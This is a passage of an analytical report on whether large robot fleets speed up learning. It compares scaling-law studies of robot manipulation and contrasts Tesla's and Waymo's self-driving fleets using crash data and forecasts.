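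With enough training tasks, it also improved success by up to 58 points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 points with unfamiliar objects. Practice on only one task made the policy worse at handling unfamiliar objects. Imitating successes brought much smaller gains outside the practised tasks. Like the phone-packing experiment without its search, this result suggests that a fleet's successes are of limited use unless something helps the policy identify which movements matter.

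Korniak and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about how to build the critic. Korniak's group found that critics learning a spread of possible values worked poorly across many tasks, and used a simpler version that predicts a single value. The systems and tasks differ too much to show who is right, but developers evidently haven't settled on a standard method.

One of the simulated experiments comes closer than the physical ones to separating the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. The researchers added training tasks either by putting one object in more rooms or by adding more objects, each in one room. Every task received the same number of attempts, so they could compare the two kinds of variety without changing the amount of data. Adding objects helped the policy with both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar rooms. Adding rooms helped in unfamiliar rooms but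 barely helped with unfamiliar objects, even when the policy had practised in 16 rooms.

If this holds for physical robots, a company would gain more breadth from a fleet that handles many different objects than from an equally large one that handles the same product in many buildings. But the experiment covered only picking things up, and the simulator scored and reset every attempt automatically. A physical fleet with equally varied work would need people to score and reset attempts, or robots that could do so reliably.

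## Whether more experience brings new skills or only fewer errors

The 96 phone-packing robots became very reliable at a job they had practised all day. Fleets will bring broad physical competence sooner only if the same experience also helps robots with jobs, places and objects they have never encountered. People disagree mainly about whether it does.

### How failures fall as data grows

A scaling law for a robot's failures usually takes the form

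failure rate = a × D^(−α),

where D is the number of effective hours, a is a constant that sets the starting level, and the exponent α determines how fast failures fall. Multiplying D by some factor k multiplies the failure rate by k^(−α), so a developer who wants to cut failures tenfold needs 10^(1/α) times as much data. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on α.

| α | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold | Years to a tenfold cut if D doubles every year |
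|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 times | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 10 times | about 2,150 times | 11.1 |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | about 4.6 million times | 22.1 |

Some failures may remain however much data a fleet gathers, for example because a gripper is too weak. Researchers often add a constant, E, to the formula to account for these failures. If E is 1 per cent, more data can cut a 5 per cent failure rate by at most a factor of five.

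The formula uses effective hours, but most studies count recordings. If effective hours grow only with the square root of recorded hours, because much of what robots record is repetitive, an exponent of 0.5 for effective hours becomes 0.25 for recorded hours. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 10,000 times as many recorded hours, rather than 100 times as many.

### What researchers have measured

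The best evidence on which recordings are useful comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used hand-held grippers to record people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained policies on recordings from one to 32 places, objects, or place-object pairs, and tested each policy on a robot in places or with objects that were not in its training recordings. Testers scored each step, and the researchers measured how far the average fell short of a perfect score.

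This shortfall followed a rough power law in the number of places and objects. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) gives the exponents as 0.45 to 0.84. The number of demonstrations mattered much less. With 64 objects spread across 16 places, the scores stopped improving at about 800 demonstrations, so the other seven-eighths of the team's more than 6,400 demonstrations added almost nothing.

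Lin and colleagues recommend 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. Four people collected enough data for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of trials in new places with new objects. This is impressive for so little work, but each policy could do only one task, and 90 per cent is far below what many customers need. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects, about 37 times as many as the team had. The team fitted each law to only six points and did not test that prediction.

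Sartor and Thompson looked at a much wider range of work, searching 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data and reported success rates. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment. Across 131 fits, the mean exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217. At the median, halving failures takes about 24 times as much data. The mean was 0.357 for physical robots and 0.262 for simulated ones.

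These averages are rough. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between 0 and 1, which excluded experiments in which more data made the robot worse or brought unusually fast gains. The typical experiment increased the data only tenfold, and some had just three data points, the minimum for fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers. The best success rates in the experiments averaged 67 per cent, so the fits give little information about the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which matters most for commercial work.

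The precision a task requires also affects how much data it needs. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), failures at inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball all fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. But the number N needed to reach a given success rate rose very steeply as the permitted error P shrank. The results fit

log N = b + k / (P − c),

where b, k and c are constants for the task and P can never shrink to c. To see the effect, set c to zero and suppose that tightening the tolerance from 4 millimetres to 2 takes ten times as many demonstrations. Tightening it from 2 millimetres to 1 would then take another 100 times as many. A company that has learned how much data its robots need to stack boxes can't assume that fitting small parts together will take a similar amount.

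### Why prediction error is not task success

Developers with the largest datasets have mostly measured prediction error, the gap between the movement a model predicts and the one a person made. They can calculate it from recordings without running a robot. Generalist reported in November 2025 that prediction error on a new task fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. The company uses this law to estimate, for example, how well a model trained on a billion recorded movements would predict the movements for handling clothes.

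*EgoScale* (2026) found a slightly different pattern in models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore. Each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same amount, rather than by the same fraction. *Motus2* (2026) reports the same pattern between 2,000 and 20,000 hours. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the error would eventually fall below zero.

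A policy can have a low prediction error and still fail, for example by following a demonstration to within a millimetre for two minutes and then releasing the box lid a moment too early. Another policy might take a different but equally good route and have a high prediction error. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often didn't match how well their robots performed, so they used human testers.

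Prediction error and success rates sometimes improve together. In *EgoScale*, prediction error was a good guide to performance on a physical robot, and Generalist found in blind comparisons that more pretraining raised success rates. Falling prediction error is therefore encouraging, but a forecaster can't convert it into a failure rate, because halving the error might halve the failures, remove nearly all of them or make no difference.

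Success rates can also mislead, as Generalist's next model shows. *GEN-1 / Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery* reports that average success on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones) rose from 64 to 99 per cent in five months. Generalist's pretraining data roughly doubled over the same period. If the extra data had caused the whole improvement, the exponent would be about 6, far higher than in the studies above. But Generalist also changed its training methods, added reinforcement learning and altered how the model runs on the robot, and these changes probably explain much of the gain.

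Exponents also depend on how developers build the model. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds power laws in imitation learning like those for language models, but the numbers in them vary with the task, the model's architecture and the method of converting images into model inputs, so an exponent from one system may not apply to its successor.

### What the phone-packing result implies

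The experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a much higher exponent than most others. Increasing the fleet from 16 robots to 96 gave the policy about six times as much experience, and failures fell from 13.3 to 1.7 per cent, or from 16 to 2 in 120 trials. The exponent is therefore

α = ln(16 / 2) / ln(96 / 16) ≈ 1.2.

If this continued, each tenfold cut in failures would take only about seven times as much data.

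But a power law will pass exactly through any two points, so two points can't show whether failures follow one. The estimate is also very sensitive to luck, because it depends on only two failures at the larger fleet size. A policy with a true failure rate of 6 per cent would do that well in about one test out of 40, and α would then be only about 0.45. With ten times as many robots again, the failure rate would be about one in 900 attempts under the high exponent and about one in 45 under the low one.

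The results for intermediate fleet sizes are inconclusive. The implied exponent is 0.8 from 16 to 32 robots, 0.6 from 32 to 64, and 2.7 from 64 to 96. With so few failures, chance could explain much of this variation. For fleets of four and eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, which a simple power law cannot describe.

The calculation also counts only the experience from the final stage of training. If D included the 10,000 hours of recordings used to train π0, the larger fleet would have increased it by only about 5 per cent, and the same drop in failures would imply an absurd exponent of about 40. A forecaster therefore needs to know which data D includes to interpret the exponent.

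Even a precise exponent would apply only to this task. A phone manufacturer could use it to help decide how many robots to buy, but it would not show how fast robots will learn other work.

### Which tasks carry over to new places and objects

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI in February, looking for evidence that robots could cope with new objects and surroundings in each. They found that developers rarely demonstrate this, and they advise readers not to assume it unless a test explicitly shows it. The table gives their findings for the 11 tasks that involve handling objects.

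| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Commercial use | Thousands of kinds of item, in a setting designed around the robot |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Works in the laboratory | None for other package types |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the laboratory | New homes and new items, mostly of familiar types |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the laboratory | New homes and new objects |
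| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Company claims for parts of the task in new homes |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | No robot has tried the full task |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits | None |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | None |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | None |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No robot has learned new recipes from a few examples |
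| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | None |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied homes it had never seen nearly as well as a comparison model trained on data from those homes, though it often needed more than one try. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that training in a modest number of different places can prepare a policy for new ones. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar laundry items in a new home. Physical Intelligence also reports that π*0.6, which learned from its own attempts, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours without interruption.

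Figure's tests in 30 homes and Sunday Robotics' laundry results strengthen the case for transfer to new homes. But they involved tidying, bed-making and laundry, the kinds of chore for which Rivière and Denain had already found transfer. Most of the other rows in the table have not had a comparable test.

A robot can do a lot of paid work without learning many new skills. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. According to Rivière and Denain, this is the strongest evidence that robots can keep folding laundry reliably in real use. The company has also shown a robot folding shirts, but its commercial work covered only simple, uniform items such as towels and napkins.

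Quick progress through a list of difficult tasks also doesn't show that skills spread from one to another. Physical Intelligence attempted the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges that included using a key and spreading peanut butter. It succeeded about 52 per cent of the time on average, after collecting less than nine hours of data for most tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the creator of the challenge says he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected some of the tasks to require a sense of force, so the result is also evidence against Brooks's view of touch. But he also says that an operator steers the robot through each task hundreds of times before training. Pretraining may have reduced the number of demonstrations, but each task still needed its own set.

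### Whether practice helps with new tasks

Sartor and Thompson's fits suggest that breadth improves more slowly than reliability. The mean exponent was 0.389 for situations like those in the training data and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut failures by 59 per cent in familiar situations and 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The gap may be smaller, because the figures come from only 15 and 27 fits, and the exponent for unfamiliar situations rose to 0.215 when the researchers dropped the poorest fits.

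Progress was even slower at first in a larger experiment from September 2026. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a model that predicts both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. The researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of data and tested them, without further training, on tasks outside that data.

| Training data (hours) | Success on the main test robot (%) | Exponent implied since the previous row |
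|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1 | |
| 1,200 | 22.6 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 27.3 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 44.1 | 0.15 |

Over the whole range, a hundredfold increase in data cut failures by only a third, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, halving the remaining failures would take more than 3,000 times as much data. But the last step brought much faster improvement than earlier steps. The larger datasets may have reached a useful level of variety, or the extra computing power may have helped, since the researchers did not hold it constant. A forecast based on the last step would be considerably more hopeful than one based on the average, which implies very slow progress.

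On the main test robot, 19 of 20 groups of skills improved between the smallest and largest datasets. The exception was using zips, which failed in all 240 trials across two kinds of robot and all four amounts of data, so more general experience does not guarantee that a robot will acquire every skill.

In a simulated fleet built by Korniak and colleagues, robots became better at picking up unfamiliar objects mainly when they had practised on objects with similar shapes. Practising with spatulas, for example, helped with knives and forks. When a critic chose among movements proposed by an unchanged policy, success with wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 per cent, mainly after the training set expanded to include bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

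Practice could also make performance worse. The best method overall, which retrained the policy itself, succeeded with only 12 per cent of wine bottles after practising on 144 tasks, well below the original policy. Retraining the whole model to imitate its own successes on 64 tasks lowered success with unfamiliar objects by 10.6 percentage points. On a second set of simulated tasks, which differed much more from one another, practice did not improve performance on new tasks and sometimes made the policy lose skills it already had.

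The strongest evidence for new skills comes from a company that pretrained its model on recordings of people. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that its model could attempt a new task after seeing one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's short-term memory, and the model's parameters don't change. Across ten tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time. After very brief training on five minutes of examples per task, its success rate rose to 83 per cent.

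The model also used methods that its examples did not show. Generalist taught it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it other tools. It swept with a banana too, but it used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing closely resembling this. The search could have missed a relevant example, and the company chose which incidents to publish, but the result is better evidence of a new skill than Levine's story about the extra T-shirt.

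These tasks were short and simple, and 59 per cent is too low for almost any job. The robot also needed someone to show it what to do, so the result falls short of broad physical competence. But it suggests another way to reach breadth. If a robot can learn each new job from five minutes of examples, or even the hour of robot data that Generalist used for each task with its previous model, a company could teach it thousands of jobs even if learning one did not help with the next. The main obstacle would then be making the robot reliable at each job, and fleet practice has worked best for improving reliability.

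### Sharing skills between different robot bodies

Data from many kinds of robot would be much more useful if a policy for one body could learn from another body's data. The RT-X project assembled Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of more than a million recordings, for this purpose, but Lin and colleagues point out that models trained on it still needed new data to work in a new environment.

*GE-Act 2.0* gives more recent evidence from a second test robot, which had little training data of its own for many skills. With about 1.2 hours of that robot's data for each skill, the model flipped objects successfully in 20 per cent of attempts and separated them in 16.7 per cent. With 3.9 hours, it passed objects successfully in 34 per cent. These rates are far too low for practical use, but 18 of the 20 skill groups improved as the total dataset grew, which suggests that recordings from elsewhere helped.

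Experience can also come from people instead of another robot. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 entirely on recordings from devices that people wore, so the model had to learn both robot control and the task from the same hour of robot data. Generalist says the model works with many different robot hands. If the company's claim is right, a company could change its hardware without losing all the experience behind its model.

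Transfer between very different hands can fail completely. *Motus2* tested models on five tasks for a dexterous robot hand, such as screwing in a light bulb and attaching an eraser. Every model received the same training on the target robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 failed every trial, as did a version of the Motus2 model that hadn't been pretrained on human recordings. With that pretraining, the Motus2 model's average success was 51 per cent, and further training on robot data raised it to 84 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate why π0.5 failed, but it shows that a widely used model with extensive robot experience can be a poor starting point for a new kind of hand.

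Even data from similar sources doesn't always combine well. Generalist compared recordings of people doing whatever they liked with recordings of somewhat more structured activities. A model trained on both had a prediction error about 3 per cent higher than a model trained on either alone. But it did better than both on a measure of whether a model's proposed movements are ones a person might plausibly make. Generalist suggests that different mixtures may suit different kinds of later training.

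A company that buys a rival's recordings, or pools data from all its own robots, therefore needs to test whether the combined dataset improves the policy it wants. A million hours from many kinds of robot may improve that policy less than far fewer hours from the right kind.

### Why a thousand robots doing one job may add little breadth

Suppose 1,000 robots all pack the same phone at identical tables. If each attempt takes two minutes, a robot makes 50 attempts in less than two hours. In the simple tasks that Lin and colleagues studied, performance with other objects and in other places improved little after about 50 demonstrations with one object in one place. Phone packing is harder and might need several times as many. Even so, the fleet would soon have learned most of what it could from that phone and table about handling other objects in other places.

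The later attempts could still make the robots more reliable, because a large fleet meets rare failures sooner and developers can then correct them.

The company could gain more breadth by spreading the same robots across different work, but findings differ on which kind of variety helps most. Lin and colleagues found it harder to prepare a policy for new places than for new objects, and recommend collecting data in as many places as possible. Korniak and colleagues found that varied objects helped more than varied rooms. The results probably differ because Lin's team used objects of one type, such as different bottles, which a robot can handle similarly, while Korniak's team used objects as different as forks and bowls, which require different grasps. In both studies, the most useful variety may be the kind that requires the robot to see or move differently.

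A good mix of experience would start with tasks that require different movements, such as folding, wiping, pouring, opening containers and using tools. For each task, the robots would handle objects of many shapes in many buildings. Some tasks should resemble each other, since skills seem to spread most easily between similar ones. Once a robot has learned its current site, moving it to a new one would add more breadth than leaving it there, though the move would interrupt its paid work.

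Assigning too few robots to each task could make the policy worse, as happened with the smallest phone-packing fleets. Dividing 1,000 robots among 50 tasks would leave 20 for each, slightly more than the 16 at which phone packing began to improve. That threshold may not apply to other tasks or training methods, especially if the robots share one policy and keep using older data. But it suggests that a company needs enough robots on each task to make the policy reliable and enough different tasks to make it general.

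Few companies can choose this mix freely, because customers decide where robots work. Household robots would gather much more varied experience in normal use, since one home contains laundry, dishes, toys, doors and furniture. Robots in a thousand homes might therefore add more breadth than a far larger number in warehouses.

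## What self-driving cars show about learning from large fleets

Companies have tested fleet learning in cars for longer, and on a far larger scale, than in any other kind of robot. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its software in control, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a few thousand driverless robotaxis. Tesla still reached driverless service years after Waymo, which suggests that the amount of experience alone does not set the pace of progress.

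### How a drive becomes training data

When a person drives, the car's cameras record the road and its computer records the steering, braking and acceleration. The recording is a demonstration, much like one from a teleoperated robot, except that the driver provides it for free during ordinary trips. If the software is driving and the person takes over, the car records an intervention.

A fleet of millions of cars produces far more data than a company can upload, so software in each car has to select what to send. Engineers can write triggers, which are rules that save a short clip when something unusual happens. A trigger might fire when the driver brakes hard or steers differently from a new model running in the background. If the cars keep mistaking a bicycle on a roof rack for a cyclist, engineers can collect similar scenes from the fleet, correct the labels, retrain the model, test it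 and send it to every car as a software update.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers selected their driving data. They sampled 30-second segments from nearly six million drives and filtered them for variety and interest, which left 447,000 hours of driving. That is 51 years, slightly less than the 57 years in Generalist's collection of human recordings. Waymo's safety drivers were in control throughout, so the study tests learning from paid human demonstrations, not a flywheel in which driverless cars supply the data.

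Updates can spread faults as well as skills. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). One update can fix a whole fleet, but until then every car is liable to make the same mistake.

### The two fleets and their records

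By mid-2026, Tesla had delivered 9.7 million vehicles and had 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to its second-quarter results. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner has to supervise it. Cars have driven more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) using FSD, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026). At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would be roughly 330 million hours, more than a third of the 876 million hours in Goldberg's data gap. Tesla has presumably trained on only a small part of that driving.

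Both companies also run driverless taxis. Waymo publishes safety data for its five longest-running areas, most recently to June 2026. Tesla released its first robotaxi safety report in October, and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) summarises it. Waymo doesn't disclose how many cars it has in each city, but Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts the places it serves. The fleet estimates come from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) and Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The Texas figures come from a state register, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

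| | Tesla | Waymo | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | over 1,300 (December 2026) | about 4,000 (October 2026) | Kothari; Stumpf |
| Vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | 1,321 | Teslarati |
| Metropolitan areas with driverless service | 6 (October 2026) | 13 (September 2026) | TecnoAndroid; Herger |
| Miles with no person supervising in the car | 3.1 million (to 18 October 2026) | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | TecnoAndroid; Waymo |
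| Injury crashes per million of those miles | 0 | 0.67 | TecnoAndroid; Waymo |
| Company's estimate for human drivers | 2.9 | 3.77 | TecnoAndroid; Waymo |

The two companies' driverless mileages can be compared reasonably well, and Waymo's is nearly 90 times as large. The Texas register treats both companies alike, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers. A company can also have more registered cars but far less driving experience.

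Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is encouraging but doesn't show that its cars are safer than Waymo's. At Waymo's rate, Tesla's cars would be expected to have about two injury crashes over that distance, and they would have none by chance about one time in eight. The distance is also too short to judge how often Tesla's cars cause serious injuries, since Waymo estimates that human drivers cause them about once every five million miles. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark.

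Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. It probably did, because otherwise the cars would have driven more than twice as many driverless miles in about six weeks as in the previous nine months.

Crash rates with a person supervising are much harder to compare. Fortune (2026) says Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in customers' cars using its driver-assistance software in the third quarter of 2025. Jacobs (2026) calculates in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the company's Austin robotaxis, which had safety monitors on board, crashed nine times in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November of that year, or once every 55,000 miles. The software can hardly have been over 100 times worse in the robotaxis. Robotaxi operators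 must report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, any contact that causes damage, and minor collisions are much more likely on city streets than on motorways.

Many of these incidents are minor. The median speed across 43 more recent Tesla robotaxi reports to NHTSA was about one mile an hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The policy is also not always responsible, since a remote operator was driving in two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

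The rate at which drivers intervene would be a better measure of how FSD is improving, but Tesla keeps its own figures private. Outsiders rely on the FSD Community Tracker, which Fortune (2025) called the most reliable public source. The tracker's volunteers decide when to use the software and when to take over, so outsiders cannot convert their results into a driverless crash rate.

Waymo's record has some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers overall. It ranged from 76 per cent lower in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute couldn't make this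 comparison for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

### Why the smaller fleet got there first

Sensors are the most disputed explanation. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, thinks there is a limit to how safe camera-only driving can be, whereas Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand". DSHR's Blog (2026) agrees with Dolgov, citing the early crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis, and adds that lidar is now cheap enough to be standard on most Chinese electric cars. If Dolgov is right, driving more miles could not make up for the missing measurements. Brooks makes a similar argument that robots without touch sensors cannot learn touch from more video.

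But Tesla's camera-only cars have since begun carrying passengers with no human supervisor in the car. So a company can start a driverless service without lidar, although it may need lidar to match Waymo's safety over hundreds of millions of miles. Comparing the two companies' crash rates can't show whether it does, because the companies differ in too many other ways.

The evidence that the choice of area matters is clearer. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so a car has the layout of a junction stored before it arrives. Tesla set out to make software for roads everywhere, a much broader problem. When it launched its own taxis, it restricted them to chosen areas and, according to Webtekno, kept them off motorways. Tesla had billions of miles of experience by then, but it still had to narrow the task before it could remove the driver.

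Waymo's engineering narrows the task further. The model that Baniodeh and colleagues studied receives the positions of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights from a separate perception system, so it doesn't have to learn to drive from raw camera images. It only has to predict how everyone will move and plan the car's path. This resembles the mixture of engineering and learning that Goldberg recommends for robots, though nobody has measured how much data it saved Waymo.

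Self-driving cars took a long time to go from driving well under supervision to driving without a human because driverless cars must be much more reliable. If a car needs a driver to take over once every 10,000 miles, its owner might see one such failure a year and consider the software excellent. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drove about 550,000 miles a day in the first half of 2026, would have had about 55 failures a day with no driver in the car to prevent a crash.

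Musk says this is the main limit on expansion. On Tesla's second-quarter call in 2026, he said regulators will "immediately clamp down" if the company injures "even one person", according to a transcript published by AllMind. Matching the average driver may not be enough either. Another Fortune article (2026) cites evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

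A mile of data from one fleet may also be more useful for training than a mile from another. Baniodeh and colleagues note that most driving data shows uneventful behaviour, such as driving straight. An owner who commutes along the same road for a year adds thousands of miles but few new situations. Waymo's safety drivers were recording busy junctions, roadworks and encounters with emergency vehicles in the cities where its taxis would operate. This could offset part of Tesla's advantage, but with more than a million Teslas using FSD, those cars must have encountered many rare events too.

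Most of Waymo's lead is explained by where it chose to operate and by how reliable a driverless service has to be. Sensors may explain some of the rest. A shortage of miles is a poor explanation for Tesla's delay, because Tesla had more miles than any other company.

### Whether more data makes a better driver

In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to measure how performance changes as training uses more computing power. Each model used five seconds of recent movement to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users, including the Waymo car.

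For each of seven computing budgets, the researchers looked for the best balance between a larger model and more training examples. If C is the computing power, N the number of parameters and D the number of examples, the best balance followed

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44.

With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They are not the α in the scaling law for failures and do not measure how much safer a car becomes with more data.

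Prediction error fell with computing power as a power law plus a constant, which represents the error that more computing power did not remove. The researchers suspect that the constant partly reflects limits of the study, such as overlapping examples and a simplified description of each scene.

They then tested whether better prediction meant better driving. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenarios. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing power rose, in a pattern similar to the fall in prediction error.

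Earlier driving studies had often found that a model's prediction error did not match how well it drove. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this was because those studies compared models with different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale. The result gives robot developers some reason to trust prediction error when they enlarge one type of model. But the failures were simulated, and some were cases of driving more cautiously or assertively than a person. The researchers also say that their range of computing budgets is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

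The study also does not isolate the effect of data, because the best models had more parameters, computing power and examples all at once. But it suggests that driving needs a lot of data relative to model size. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for examples. If robot manipulation behaves similarly, data will matter more to robot companies than language-model developers' experience would suggest.

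Every drive by a self-driving car also records how other people drive, which is data that most robots lack. Waymo's researchers trained models without their own car's movements, then tested how well the models predicted those movements. Ten miles of observing other road users improved the predictions as much as two to three miles of demonstrations from the car itself. All the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, so recordings from other vehicles might be less useful. A warehouse robot could learn from nearby workers in a similar way, but a human hand differs from a gripper much more than one car differs from another.

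An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of data. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it used 30,000 hours of driving and found that performance followed a power law with the amount of data, both in prediction and when the model was in control. Adding examples of rare scenarios brought particularly large gains, which supports the use of triggers.

Waymo's record on the road offers a rougher test. An older edition of its safety page reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025. Subtracting that edition's totals from the June totals gives an injury crash rate of about 0.6 per million over the next 100 million miles. The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off stayed at about 0.3 per million. So the fleet's driverless mileage grew by more than half, while its crash rate improved slightly or not at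 all.

This is weaker evidence against fleet learning than it appears. Waymo kept the same crash rate while expanding onto unfamiliar streets, which is an achievement in itself. Its figures also count crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and a robotaxi can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. Some of the remaining crash rate may therefore be like the constant E in a scaling law, which more data cannot reduce.

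### Forecasts and what happened

At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The prediction relied on cars Tesla had already sold. According to AlphaStreet, Musk later repeated the idea on an earnings call, saying that millions of cars would "with a software update become full self-driving cars". In December 2026, Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis, and a million robotaxis is now a target in Musk's pay package.

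His shorter forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2025, he told investors that robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of the year, as Jacobs reports. By October, the company had reduced the forecast to eight to ten metropolitan areas, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call* (2025). At the end of the year, it had robotaxis with safety monitors in Austin and a ride service with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

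Tesla's next forecast, that it would add seven markets in the first half of 2026, came closer. By October, it was carrying passengers in five of them, but not yet in Phoenix or Las Vegas. Its plan to remove people from the cars in much of Austin by the end of 2025 also slipped only slightly, since its count of driverless miles begins on 22 January 2026.

Waymo has missed targets too. In February 2026, it served six metropolitan areas and planned to launch in 20 new cities that year, according to Fortune. By 1 September, it had added seven areas. It has also kept expanding within its existing areas, adding nearly 250 square miles across five of them within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

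Data may have played a larger part in Waymo's slow start. Kothari reports that the company's first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. A small fleet takes a long time to encounter rare events and to demonstrate that it can handle them. Tesla, by contrast, fitted its first Autopilot hardware in 2014 and spent more than a decade gathering experience before it could remove the person from the car.

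Tesla's fleet data could still prove valuable. Tesla went from a dozen or so monitored taxis in June 2025 to driverless service in six areas by the following autumn, a much faster expansion than Waymo's early one. Data from customers' cars across the country may have helped the software work in new cities. But Tesla also started later, with better AI methods and computers, and chose states with few restrictions, so its quick expansion doesn't show how much the data contributed.

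### How far the analogy holds

Building a large fleet is harder with robots than it was with cars. A car is useful while a person drives it, so Tesla could sell millions of them before its software could drive without supervision. Few people would buy a household robot that they had to steer through every chore. Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem hardly applied to Tesla, yet driverless service still took more than a decade.

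*Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* (2025), a post on Haoru's Robotics Blog, proposes charging customers for chores done by robots that remote workers supervise. One worker might watch three to five robots and take control when, for example, a large pot won't fit in the dishwasher. Each takeover would provide a useful training example. But Tesla's customers pay for the car and do the driver's work themselves, whereas a robot company would have to pay its supervisors. The service therefore can't make money until the robots do most of the work unaided.

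Paid work does not always cover the cost of data, even for a mature fleet. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The cars still record data on these miles but earn no fares. The cost of robot data, which Hausman calls "basically negative", likewise depends on how much of a robot's time customers pay for.

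Driving is also a much narrower problem than ordinary manual work, which should have made cars the easier case for fleet learning. A car has to choose its speed and direction, avoid touching anything and follow rules that are similar from one street to the next. A household robot has to touch things constantly, and the right movement differs between a wet plate, a shirt and a jar lid. Experience at one junction helps a car at the next, but experience pressing coffee grounds did not help Physical Intelligence's robots fold boxes.

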